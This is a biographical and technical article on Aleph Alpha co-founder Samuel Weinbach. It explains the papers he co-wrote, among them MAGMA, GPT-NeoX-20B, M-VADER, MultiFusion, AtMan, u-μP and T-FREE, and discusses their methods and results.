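# Samuel Weinbach, co-founder of Aleph Alpha: career, research and roles

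## Early career and the founding of Aleph Alpha, to 2021

Samuel Weinbach is a German AI researcher and executive. In 2019 he and Jonas Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that builds language models for businesses and public bodies, and he later became its Co-Chief Research Officer. He has co-written research papers since 2020, most of them about how to build, train or explain such models. The bibliography *Samuel Weinbach* has at least ten entries for 2020 to 2024, including one paper listed twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. The earliest paper on his page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, is from 2022.

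A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Most large language models use a neural-network design called the transformer. Its most important step is attention, in which the model calculates how relevant each part of the input is to every other part. In the sentence "The committee read the report and rejected it", attention allows the model to connect "it" with the report rather than the committee.

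### Education and work before 2019

Little public information exists about Weinbach's life before Aleph Alpha. The company history on Aleph Alpha's *About Us* page describes him as a "Deloitte AI Expert". MDWiki's *Aleph Alpha*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, gives the only fuller account. It states that Weinbach earned a degree in business administration and worked from 2010 at Deloitte, the international accounting and consulting firm, where he built an analytics institute that led AI projects for corporate clients. It cites a March 2023 article on the German finance site finanzen.net. No reliable public source confirms the degree or the 2010 start date, or gives a university or an exact job title.

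Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*, wrote that veterans of Apple and Deloitte founded the company. Andrulis had worked at both firms, so the phrase could describe him alone.

### The founding and the first funding

Andrulis studied industrial engineering at Karlsruhe, and his earlier jobs included consulting at Deloitte and running Pallas Ludens, a computer-vision start-up he founded, according to The Org's *Jonas Andrulis*. He then spent three years managing AI research in Apple's Special Projects Group and later worked on AI research for Siri, according to Unternehmertag's speaker biography, *Jonas Andrulis*. Both founders had worked at Deloitte, but it is unclear from public accounts whether they met there.

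They founded the company in Heidelberg in January 2019. Lüber (2024), in *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base*, attributes the choice of city to Andrulis, who preferred to be near Karlsruhe and the research universities around Stuttgart, although Berlin or Munich would have been the obvious place for a start-up. Aleph Alpha says the founders' vision was "to research and build the foundational technology for an era of strong AI". Strong AI here means AI with broad abilities rather than a program for one task.

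That wording is the company's later account of its beginnings. The earliest dated statement of its aims comes from January 2021, when it announced its first outside funding and said that it would develop "European Artificial General Intelligence". EU-Startups (2021) reported that the first step would be a German counterpart to GPT-3, the large language model of the American company OpenAI, for customers with high security needs. Customers would reach the models through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. The commercial argument was that a ministry or a manufacturer with sensitive data might not want to send it to a supplier outside Europe. AI that a country or organisation can run under its own control and law, without depending on foreign suppliers, is usually called sovereign AI.

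The January announcement concerned a seed round of €5.3 million from three German venture-capital firms, LEA Partners, 468 Capital and Cavalry Ventures. It was the largest seed investment either of the first two had made. UVC Partners' press release for the next round, *Aleph Alpha secures €23 Million Series A funding* (2021), dates the seed round to November 2020. Earlybird, Lakestar and UVC Partners led the Series A in July 2021, and the three seed investors also took part, bringing the total raised to €28.3 million. The company planned, among other things, to build computing infrastructure in the EU for training models like GPT-3. It also pointed to its ties with the Technical University of Darmstadt and with EleutherAI, an open-source community of AI researchers.

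Weinbach is rarely mentioned in these announcements. In January, the investors referred only to Andrulis and his team. The July release names Weinbach as co-founder, and Hendrik Brandis of Earlybird praised "the exceptional team around Jonas and Samuel", but Andrulis is the only person quoted from the company.

According to UVC Partners, Aleph Alpha intended to offer text, vision and strategy models. The earliest paper in Weinbach's bibliography is about strategy.

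### The 2020 paper on explaining superhuman strategies

The paper dates from November 2020, the month of the seed round. Weinbach is the fourth of five authors. He, Andrulis and Grégory Schott wrote for Aleph Alpha, and Ole Meyer and Volker Gruhn for the University of Duisburg-Essen. It is a short position paper that argues for a direction of research. The five do not state who contributed what, so its ideas cannot be credited to Weinbach in particular.

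Its subject is deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, its environment returns a reward (for a win, say), and the training algorithm adjusts the network to earn more reward over the long run. The designers specify the problem but don't have to supply a good solution, so the result can be better than anything an expert would have devised. By 2020 the best evidence for this came from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed the best human players of the board game Go in 2016, and a year later a successor learned to play even better from the rules alone. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five followed in the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

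Nothing comparable had happened in business or defence. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) suspected that a large part of the reason was that people could not understand the strategies such systems find, and so would not accept them. They based their argument on three conditions derived from research on how new business models displace old ones: real problems of the right kind must exist, machines must have the potential to beat human strategists at them, and people must trust the machines enough to act on the result.

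In discussing whether such problems exist, Andrulis and colleagues began with the tools planners already have. Game theory and operations research came into strategic use with the Second World War and spread during the Cold War, and firms later adopted them for pricing and logistics. Another tool is scenario planning, in which experts think through several possible futures. These methods work as long as the planner can simplify the problem. Andrulis and colleagues listed seven kinds of complexity that make simplifying difficult, and used Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, to show that a trained system could cope with all seven at once.

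| Kind of complexity | What it means | Example from Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over space and time | The right action depends on past and future states as well as on what is visible now | Successful moves take coordination and planning |
| Collaboration | The best action depends on what partners and rivals do | Five players on each side have to act as a team |
| Decisions under uncertainty | Information is incomplete or doubtful | Neither team has full information about the game |
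| Resource management | Short-term resources serve a long-term goal, and a good decision may look bad for a while | Players build up resources over a long match |
| Modelling opponents and learning | A player learns from experience and adapts to the other side | Players know little about their rivals' actions and must adjust |
| Adversarial planning in real time | Rewards are rare, so plans have to reach far ahead | The only meaningful reward is the win or loss at the end, and play is live |
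| Huge numbers of states and actions | There are far more variables and options than in a classical strategy game | A match has up to 80,000 turns, with up to 170,000 possible actions at each |

The table is good evidence about Dota 2 but weaker evidence about the world outside the game. The paper refers to pricing, logistics and conflict research, but it gives no worked example in which the older planning tools fail and a trained system succeeds.

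The evidence for superhuman potential again comes from games, and it is striking. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go professionals, surprised everyone. DeepMind later wrote that this and other moves had overturned centuries of received wisdom, and that players at all levels had studied them since. William Lee, a Dota 2 player who lost to OpenAI Five, said the system did things he had never seen anyone do, and that he and other players went on to copy its style. Millions of people had looked for good strategies in both games for years, and in Go for centuries, and had missed these.

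Andrulis and colleagues conceded that nobody can guarantee finding such a strategy for any given problem, but argued that the record in complex games makes it reasonable to expect such strategies in real applications too. This step is the most open to doubt, because a game has exact rules, an undisputed final score and a simulator in which the system can practise any number of times. A company that wants to enter a new market has none of these unless somebody builds a simulation of the market, and then the quality of the strategy depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

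This difference between games and the world also makes trust hard. An engineer who doubts a Go program can let it play a few thousand games and count the wins, but a company cannot enter the same market a thousand times. A representative test of a strategy is therefore often impossible, and an expert who follows the machine's advice entrusts something important to it without being able to check the advice fully.

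Earlier research had found four factors in trust in AI: transparency, reliability, tangibility and the nature of the task. The paper concentrates on transparency and reliability because they do not depend on the specific system. It translates reliability into robustness, meaning steady performance when inputs or surroundings change, and transparency into explainability, the ability to show a person why an AI system gave a particular output. Either property may earn a system some trust, and having both earns it more.

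Robustness was poor in 2020. Trained agents generalised badly to situations they had not met, and even crude attempts to mislead them could badly damage their performance. Changing the random seed, the number that starts off the chance elements of training, could also produce a drastically different result. Because robustness was so uncertain and real-world trials were often not an option, people had to rely mainly on explanation.

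The five thought the explanation methods of the time could not do this. One common method is to train a second, simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the first. The simpler model soon has too many rules for people to follow, and simplifying it will probably lose whatever made the strategy superior. Other methods hide parts of the input to find out which parts the result depends on. They work well for images, which people take in at a glance, but much less well for large tables of figures. Engineers can also inspect a network directly, for instance by measuring how sensitive its output is to each variable, but a supply-chain planner or a military officer can do little with the result.

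In a survey of explanation methods for reinforcement learning, also from 2020, Puiutta and Veith had concluded that a method makes a model's behaviour predictable if it presents its information in a form ordinary users understand. In the paper, Andrulis and colleagues objected that this assumes an expert who understands the problem perfectly and can easily judge the right action. That assumption breaks down with a superhuman strategy, which contradicts the expert's intuition. To make move 37 predictable, an explanation would have had to teach a professional something new about Go. Andrulis and colleagues saw more promise in contrastive explanations, which compare one option with another, but only three of the thirteen papers in the survey offered them.

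Their own proposal is domain-level explainability, which means giving explanations in a field's own terms to an expert in that field who knows nothing about machine learning. They drew four requirements for it from scenario planning. The paper gives no example, but one would be a freight company whose system advises it to close a profitable depot.

The managers would first want the system's projections of what would happen after the closure, including how competitors will react and when the early losses will turn into gains. They would want to test hypothetical scenarios, such as whether the advice still holds if fuel prices double or a rival opens a depot next door. Under the heading of risk, transparency and safety, they would need to know how much could go wrong through chance or through unpredictable partners and competitors. They would also need a measure of the model's own uncertainty,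 so that the system warns them when their situation, such as a long port strike, is unlike anything in its training. Classical scenario planning already deals with projections and what-if questions, mostly in words. Andrulis and colleagues hoped that reinforcement learning would also quantify the risk and the model's uncertainty.

The paper proposes no method for building a system that meets the four requirements. It includes no trained agent or experiment, and it leaves it to future studies to show that this kind of explanation is possible at all. Weinbach returned to explainability in 2023 as a co-author of AtMan, but that method is for transformers, not strategic agents. The paper also does not address the problem that the freight company's projections and what-if answers would come from the same system whose judgement the managers doubt, so a bad strategy could come with projections as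 persuasive as those of a brilliant one. Of the four requirements, only the measure of model uncertainty offers some protection against this, and only if the system can identify where its model is unreliable.

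## Language, image and explanation models, 2021 to 2023

The 2020 position paper on game strategies had no follow-up. The next entry in the bibliography *Samuel Weinbach*, from December 2021, is about enabling a language model to process images. All later entries concern language models or image generators built on them, which fits Aleph Alpha's plan for a German counterpart to GPT-3. Four more papers of this kind appeared by May 2023.

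### MAGMA

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input, here text and images. The strongest such models of 2021 needed enormous amounts of data. SimVLM, for instance, processed about 4 billion image-text pairs during training. *MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) describes a less resource-intensive method, which adapts an already trained language model to accept images without changing any of that model's parameters. Weinbach is the third of five authors. Constantin Eichenberg and Sidney Black contributed equally and, like Weinbach, were affiliated with Aleph Alpha. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank were at Heidelberg University.

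MAGMA's language model is GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is free to download. Like other language models, GPT-J first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It can process any list of the right length, so it can also take in a picture that has been converted into embeddings. MAGMA does this conversion with an image encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder reduces the picture to a 12-by-12 grid of features, and a small layer called the image prefix turns the 144 grid cells into 144 embeddings, which go in front of the text.

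The other new parts are the adapters, small networks that sit inside the layers of GPT-J. An adapter takes a list of numbers h from its layer and computes

A(h) = h + λ · W_up · φ(W_down · h)

In the final model, W_down compresses the list to an eighth of its length, φ sets negative values to zero, and W_up restores the full length. The adapter then scales the result by λ and adds it to the original list. Training adjusted the image encoder, the image prefix and the adapters. GPT-J's parameters stayed frozen, so removing the adapters restores the original language model.

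The training task was to predict captions token by token. The final model was trained on 7.6 million samples, about 0.2% of the number used for SimVLM. In preliminary runs on four sets of questions about pictures, adapters modestly raised the average score, from 20.4 without them to 22.6 in the best version. The gain was largest when the adapters also covered the attention step.

Eichenberg and colleagues then trained the model further on each benchmark and compared it with the best comparable results of the time.

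| Benchmark | Task | MAGMA | Best comparable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | Questions about a picture that need outside knowledge | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| VQA 2.0 | General questions about a picture | 68.0 | 75.5 |
| GQA | Questions about space and relations in a picture | 54.5 | 72.1 |
| VizWiz | Questions from visually impaired people | 35.4 | 54.7 |
| SNLI-VE | Does the picture support a given statement? | 79.0 | 86.3 |
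| NoCaps | Captions for unusual objects (CIDEr score) | 93.6 | 112.2 |
| CoCo | Captions for everyday scenes (CIDEr score) | 91.2 | 143.3 |

MAGMA led on one of seven benchmarks, by 1.2 points. That benchmark depends most on general knowledge, which GPT-J had learned from text and retained. On the other six, the lighter training method weakened results, most visibly on spatial questions and captions. The model was also sensitive to wording. Before the extra training, starting the prompt with "A picture of" raised its CoCo caption score from 7.5 to 57.1. Aleph Alpha published the code and a trained model, and three of Weinbach's next four papers build on MAGMA or use it for experiments.

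### GPT-NeoX-20B and Luminous

The exception is GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters from EleutherAI, the open-source research community that Aleph Alpha had named as a partner in 2021. Sidney Black, the co-author of MAGMA, led the development of GPT-NeoX-20B. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists Weinbach last of seventeen authors because the names after the first three are in alphabetical order. The paper's statement of individual contributions credits him and four others with implementing the training infrastructure, and him and three of those four with scaling experiments and optimisation. None of the other four papers is as specific about what he did.

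A model of this size, together with the data needed to train it, did not fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so the team spread each copy of the model over eight. They cut the stack of layers into four stages and divided the calculations of each stage between two GPUs. Each of their twelve servers held eight GPUs, so the heaviest traffic stayed inside one server. Training ran for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or roughly 470 billion tokens in all.

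GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher than FairSeq's open 13-billion-parameter model on 22 of 32 evaluations and lower on four, with the other six within the margin of error. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised its average score by 0.060, compared with 0.018 for the FairSeq model.

To its developers' knowledge, the model was the largest dense language model that anyone could download when it was released. (In a dense model, all the parameters take part in processing every token.) Black and colleagues considered the release their most important contribution. They argued that safety researchers outside a few rich organisations needed direct access to such models, and that governments and companies able to train their own were much more likely to do large-scale harm with one than a random individual was.

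In the same month, April 2022, Aleph Alpha released its own Luminous models. The company calls Luminous "the world's first multimodal and multilanguage large language model". That could only be true of the combination, since SimVLM and MAGMA had already joined text and images in 2021 and multilingual language models already existed. The company history does not credit individuals, so Weinbach's part in Luminous is unclear.

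*M-VADER*, a December 2022 paper with Weinbach as first author, gives some technical details of Luminous. The 13-billion-parameter version was trained on about 400 billion tokens in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Its design largely follows GPT-3's, but it encodes the position of each token differently, using the same method as GPT-NeoX-20B.

### Images from mixed prompts

M-VADER is the only paper in the bibliography with Weinbach as first author. His nine co-authors, among them Eichenberg and Björn Deiseroth, worked at Aleph Alpha or the Technical University of Darmstadt. M-VADER generates images, whereas MAGMA describes them.

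The picture comes from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a prompt. The team used Stable Diffusion, a public model that normally takes a text prompt. They replaced its text encoder with Luminous 13B, extended with MAGMA's image components, so that a prompt could mix words and pictures. A user could supply a portrait and ask for a red hat, or combine an astronaut with a horse.

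In a prompt that combines a picture with text, the picture fills 144 positions and a typical caption between 10 and 20, so the picture outweighs the words. M-VADER corrects this in the attention step, where the model gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Before the conversion, M-VADER adds log θ to a token's score. A θ of 1 changes nothing, 0.5 halves the token's weight relative to the others, and 0 removes the token. Lowering θ for all 144 picture positions gives the words more influence.

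The paper shows example pictures but doesn't measure image quality. *MultiFusion* (Bellagente, Brack and colleagues, 2023) provided measurements in May 2023 and appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Weinbach is the last of its fourteen authors and, according to a note, supervised the work equally with Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt. The others came from Aleph Alpha, TU Darmstadt, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the Hessian AI centre hessian.AI, Stability AI, the University of Texas and LAION, which publishes image-text datasets.

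MultiFusion joins ready-made parts in much the same way, and training it took less than 5% of the computing needed to train a comparable image generator from scratch. It accepts prompts in five languages, even though the image generator was trained only on English captions, because the language model gives a sentence and its translation nearly the same embedding.

With text prompts alone, MultiFusion's pictures were about as realistic as Stable Diffusion's. Its best score on FID, a measure of distance from real photographs where lower is better, was 9.90, compared with 9.74 for Stable Diffusion. In a harder task, Bellagente and colleagues asked for two objects in two colours, such as a red apple and a yellow banana, and had people check the results. Stable Diffusion got both objects and colours right in 30% of images. MultiFusion did so in 58% when the prompt included a picture of each object,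 but in only 22% without those pictures. The gain therefore came from the pictures in the prompt, which Stable Diffusion could not accept.

Unlike GPT-NeoX-20B, MultiFusion was not for download. Bellagente and colleagues withheld its parameters because the underlying image data contained inappropriate material.

### AtMan

The M-VADER team had changed attention to control a picture. A month later, in *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb et al., 2023), Weinbach and others used a similar change to show which parts of a prompt a model's answer depends on. Weinbach is third of the six authors and contributed equally with Deiseroth and Mayukh Deb, who were also at Aleph Alpha. The other three, Manuel Brack, Patrick Schramowski and Kersting, worked at TU Darmstadt and the DFKI, and Deiseroth also had a Darmstadt post. All but Deb later wrote the T-FREE paper on tokenizers together.

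Existing explanation methods needed too much memory or time for a commercial service. Gradient methods work backwards from the output to calculate how strongly each input affected it, and storing the intermediate results almost doubles the memory a model needs. Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again, which takes little memory but a lot of time. The two best known, LIME and SHAP, would have needed several hundred thousand runs.

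AtMan is a perturbation method that changes attention rather than the text. A transformer calculates a table of raw attention scores H, converts them into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to mix the contents V of the tokens:

H = QKᵀ / √d, output = softmax(H) · V

Q and K are numbers the model derives from the tokens in order to compare them, and d is their length. To suppress token i, AtMan multiplies its column of H by 1 − f, in every layer of the model. Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9, so a tenth of the raw score remains. They then measure how much the loss L rises, L being the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer:

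score(i) = L(answer, with token i suppressed) − L(answer)

In an invented example, a model is given the prompt "The tank is full but the pump has failed, so the flow will" and assigns the answer "stop" a probability of 0.8. If suppressing "failed" cuts the probability to 0.2, the loss rises from 0.22 to 1.61, and "failed" scores the difference, 1.39. If suppressing "full" cuts it to 0.7, "full" scores 0.13, so the explanation would highlight "failed". The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a drop from 0.08 to 0.02 would also score 1.39.

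Suppressing one token at a time fails when the same information occurs in several places. If a panda covers thirty patches of a picture, hiding one of them changes almost nothing, so every patch looks unimportant. AtMan therefore suppresses related tokens together. It compares their embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. If a token's similarity s to the chosen token is at least 0.7, AtMan multiplies its raw scores by 1 − f·s. With f = 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, that leaves 28% of the score.

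AtMan's multiplication can increase the weight of a token it is meant to suppress. Raw attention scores can be negative, and a tenth of −5 is −0.5, so a token with very little weight gains some. M-VADER avoids this by adding a logarithm instead. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried M-VADER's rule, which did slightly better for single tokens and slightly worse for groups of related ones, and they kept the multiplication.

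AtMan used about as much memory as running the model normally. The main competing method, a gradient method for transformers by Hila Chefer and colleagues, needed more than twice as much, and with a 34-billion-parameter model it exceeded the 80 gigabytes of a large GPU even after optimisation. AtMan was slower because it needs one run for every token it tests. Explaining a picture took one to three seconds of computing time, about ten times as long as Chefer's method, although the runs can be done in parallel.

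Deiseroth and colleagues tested accuracy with GPT-J on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in a given paragraph, and with MAGMA on 27,871 pictures from the OpenImages collection. They defined precision as the share of the highlighting that falls on the part people had marked as correct.

| Method | Precision on text (SQuAD) | Precision on pictures (OpenImages) |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
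| Chefer's method | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Input × Gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| GradCAM | not applicable | 55.2 |

AtMan's memory saving is a stronger result than its accuracy. On text, AtMan and Chefer's method scored about the same, with Chefer's slightly ahead on recall, the share of the marked part that the highlighting covers. AtMan's lead on pictures is clearer but smaller than it looks. The marked objects filled 56% of the average picture, so highlighting everything equally would have scored about 56. Deiseroth and colleagues also chose AtMan's two settings on a sample of OpenImages but left most of the rival methods untuned.

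Another example in the paper used an employment contract and the question of which country it was based on. AtMan highlighted the passage that mentions the laws of Michigan. It split the contract into about 50 chunks, which cut the number of runs to 50.

In April 2023, three months after the preprint, Aleph Alpha introduced what it calls the "world's first explainability function for LLMs". The timing and the shared authors suggest that the function used AtMan, but the company history does not mention the paper. The claim could be true of commercial products. It would be wrong about research, since the AtMan paper compares its method with older ones that also work on language models.

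### What an attribution score explains

AtMan measures how much less likely an answer becomes if the model attends less to a given part of the input. The score does not show how the model combined the parts, or whether the answer is true. If a model misreads a contract, the highlight can look just as neat over the wrong clause. The 2020 position paper had called for far more, including projections and what-if questions. Deiseroth and colleagues called "what an explanation is" a rather undefined question, and claimed only to show which input makes the output diverge.

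The score can be misleading even as an answer to that question. If the invented prompt said that the pump had failed and that someone had closed the valve, either fact would be enough to stop the flow. Suppressing one would therefore hardly change the probability, and both could score close to zero. Grouping related tokens helps only if "failed" and "closed" have similar embeddings.

A model with damped attention may also behave differently from the original. Deiseroth and colleagues argued that AtMan avoids unnatural inputs because it does not change the contents of the tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation may rely only on kinds of change that were present in the model's training. Perturbation methods generally fail this standard, and AtMan would too, because GPT-J and MAGMA were not trained with attention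 scores at a tenth of their value. Gradient methods fail another condition in the same paper, because their scores do not reliably predict the effect of actually changing the input.

Explanations depend heavily on the method used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. Tests meant to settle which method is right also have problems. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that two common measures can favour methods that give high scores to many words, because more of the text is then kept during the test. After they corrected for this, no method dominated on the measure of whether the highlighted words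 are sufficient for the answer.

When a model writes a long answer, its earlier words become part of the input for later ones. A highlight on those earlier words explains how the text continued, but a user may also mistake it for evidence about the original question. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

Other recent work is more favorable to AtMan's basic idea, which is to approximate the effect of leaving out one piece of input at a time. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), a study of a rival family of methods, used leave-one-out as the ground truth. *Noiser* (2025) compared ten methods on six newer language models. It did not test AtMan, but it did test occlusion, a close relative that blanks out one token at a time. On LongRA, a set of short passages in which the word to be predicted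 depends on a distant earlier word, occlusion came second with an average of 3.0, behind the new method Noiser at 5.1 and ahead of the best gradient method at 2.6.

Attribution can also be useful without being a full explanation. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), researchers used it to diagnose 60 wrong outputs of language models. Changing the tokens ranked highest by the AttnLRP method fixed all 60, with an average of 1.7 tokens changed per output.

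## Training efficiency and tokenizers, 2023 to 2025

From October 2023, Weinbach's papers deal mainly with the cost of language models. Two are about training models more efficiently. The others are about why models cost more and perform worse in languages other than English. The most ambitious of these, T-FREE, eliminates the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it.

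### Cheaper training runs

The GPT-NeoX-20B team had spread training over many GPUs by running several copies of the model, dividing up its layers and splitting the calculations within them. But copies take up memory, later layers have to wait for earlier ones, and GPUs that share a layer must constantly exchange results.

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), by Hagemann, Weinbach, Konstantin Dobler, Maximilian Schall and Gerard de Melo, compared many layouts for dividing training among GPUs, using memory-saving techniques that earlier comparisons had lacked. The main advice was to process one text sequence at a time in each copy of the model. Processing more at once fills the memory, which forces engineers to split the model further or calculate intermediate results twice, and it lengthens the wait between layers. The best layout for a 13-billion-parameter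 model of Meta's Llama design used 70.5% of the GPUs' theoretical computing power. Aleph Alpha still processed one sequence at a time for the models it described in 2026.

The other efficiency paper, *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2024), is about settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Teams usually find good settings by trial and error. This is too expensive on a large model, so they would like to tune a small one instead, but the best values for a small model are often wrong for a large one. An existing method, μP (Maximal Update Parametrization), adjusts starting values and step sizes to the model's width so that the best settings stay roughly the same. *u-μP* combines it with Unit Scaling, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a typical size of about one when training begins.

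In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each output is a sum of 4,096 products. If the inputs and parameters are random numbers of typical size one, the sum has a typical size of √4,096, or 64, so the layer divides it by 64 to bring it back to about one. Numbers near one also suit 8-bit formats, which are faster than the usual 16-bit formats but cover a narrower range.

Models trained with u-μP matched or improved on the loss of comparable μP models and trained in 8-bit form without special adjustments. Aleph Alpha published research models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in both formats. Weinbach is ninth of the ten authors, who worked at Aleph Alpha and the British chip company Graphcore. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

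### What an English tokenizer costs

Many tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, until it has, say, 64,000 tokens. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens. Many German words stay in pieces because they appear less often and because German writes compounds as one word. Aleph Alpha's *Breaking Free of Tokenizers* gives the example of "Bundeskanzler", which takes four tokens, while "chancellor" takes one. Every extra token uses memory and computing time.

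For *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023), Ali, Fromm, Thellmann and colleagues trained 24 models with 2.6 billion parameters each, some in one language and some in several, and varied the tokenizer's algorithm and settings. An English-centred tokenizer severely reduced the performance of multilingual models and raised training costs by up to 68%. The researchers also tested two common ways of judging a tokenizer without training a model: fertility, the average number of tokens per word, and parity, which compares the token counts of the same text in two languages. Neither reliably predicted the finished model's performance.

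Many of the same researchers then built Teuken-7B, a model with its own multilingual tokenizer, through the German research consortium OpenGPT-X. As described in *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024), the model covers all 24 official EU languages, and about 60% of its training text was in languages other than English. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X*, the tokenizer makes training and running multilingual applications particularly energy-efficient. The institute offers a version that companies may use and adapt for free.

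Weinbach is 18th of 21 authors on the tokenizer study and 27th of 39 on the Teuken paper, and how much he contributed to either is unclear. On T-FREE he is last of five authors, a position that in this field often goes to the senior researcher. The other four are the Darmstadt collaborators from AtMan.

### How T-FREE represents a word

Teuken's developers responded to the problem with a better tokenizer. *T-FREE* (Deiseroth, Brack and colleagues, 2024) proposed building a word's embedding directly from its letters.

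The team's criticism of ordinary tokenizers extended beyond German. Such a tokenizer gives each token an arbitrary number, which the model uses to look up an embedding in a large table. "Word" and "word" have unrelated numbers, so the model must learn the meaning of each separately. In the tokenizers the team examined, between 15% and 35% of the vocabulary consisted of near-duplicates that differed only in capitalization, a leading space or similar details. The tables also require many parameters. Command-R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and uses 6.3 billion parameters for its input table and the matching output layer.

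T-FREE first cuts the text at spaces, punctuation marks and digits, so "Hello" is one unit. It then adds a space at each end, written here as an underscore, and takes every overlapping group of three characters:

`_He   Hel   ell   llo   lo_`

A five-letter word has five of these trigrams. T-FREE then uses a hash function to assign each trigram to several rows, or slots, in an embedding table with only 8,000 rows. A hash function turns any piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If the hash of "ell" is 1,234,567, dividing it by 8,000 leaves a remainder of 2,567, so one of the slots for "ell" is 2,567.

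Seven different hashes give each trigram seven slots, so "Hello" gets 35, apart from chance collisions. Its embedding is the sum of those 35 rows. Words share slots, but there are so many combinations that two words are very unlikely to share all of them.

In the team's larger models, three of the seven hashes ignored capitalization. "Hello" and "hello" have three trigrams in common, which gives 21 shared slots. Their other two trigrams differ only in the capitalization of the H and add three shared slots each, so the two spellings share 27 of 35 slots before any training.

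Words with similar spellings can have different meanings, though. "House" and "mouse" share three of their five trigrams. The company's blog post gives the near-identity of "telephone" and the German "Telefon" as a more favorable example, but even ignoring capitalization, only three of the seven trigrams in "Telefon" occur in "telephone". Training has to separate "house" from "mouse" and bring "telephone" and "Telefon" closer together.

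### How it predicts the next word

An ordinary model calculates one probability for every token in its vocabulary, and exactly one token is the right answer. In T-FREE, the right answer is a set of slots. If the next word is "Hello", training pushes the model to give a high probability to the word's 35 slots and a low one to all the others. The loss adds up the errors over all v slots:

L = −Σⱼ [ yⱼ log ŷⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − ŷⱼ) ]

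Here yⱼ is 1 if slot j belongs to the next word and 0 otherwise, and ŷⱼ is the model's probability for that slot.

To turn slots back into text, T-FREE uses a 100,000-word dictionary, with the 80,000 most frequent words in the English training data and 20,000 from German data. It computes each word's slots in advance, averages the model's probabilities over them, and can then choose the word with the highest average. If the model assigns 0.9 to every slot of "Hello" and 0.1 to every other slot, "Hello" scores 0.9. "Help" scores 0.5 because it shares two of its four trigrams with "Hello", while an unrelated word scores about 0.1, so the runners-up tend to be words with similar spelling.

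T-FREE can read any word, but it can only produce whole words that are in its dictionary. In the English data, 100,000 words covered more than 95% of the text in every category. The limitation matters for German because speakers form new compounds all the time, and 20,000 entries will miss many of them. Deiseroth and colleagues present the dictionary as an advantage because users can add or remove words. They also expected it to reduce invented answers, but did not test this.

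### The saving and the evidence

At a width of 4,096, an input table with 64,000 entries has about 262 million parameters, and an output layer of the same size brings the total to 524 million. With 8,000 entries each, the total falls to 66 million, a reduction of 87.5%, which the paper reports as "more than 85%". The percentage depends only on the number of entries, so it is the same at any width.

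The reduction in parameters applies only to these two layers. The smaller test model shrank from 1.07 to 0.84 billion parameters, more than a fifth, and the larger one from 3.11 to 2.77 billion, about a tenth. In a very large model, the two layers make up a much smaller share of the parameters, so the percentage reduction is close to zero. Peak memory use during training also fell, from 68 to 38 gigabytes in one test of the smaller model.

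Deiseroth and colleagues compared the smaller models on 18 English benchmarks. The version with 8,000 slots scored higher on average than a model with an ordinary 64,000-token vocabulary. With 2,000 slots or fewer, some scores dropped sharply.

They also counted tokens per word on Wikipedia texts in several languages:

| Tokenizer (vocabulary size) | English | German | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
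| Unigram, built on English text (64,000) | 1.28 | 2.00 | 11.43 | 9.46 |
| Mistral (32,000) | 1.40 | 1.93 | 2.56 | 4.72 |
| Llama 3 (128,000) | 1.23 | 1.82 | 2.21 | 1.97 |
| Gemma (256,000) | 1.18 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 1.79 |
| Command-R (255,000) | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| T-FREE | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.09 |

T-FREE stays close to one token per word because it splits text into words. Shorter sequences save computing time, but Ali and colleagues found that they indicate little about the model's quality.

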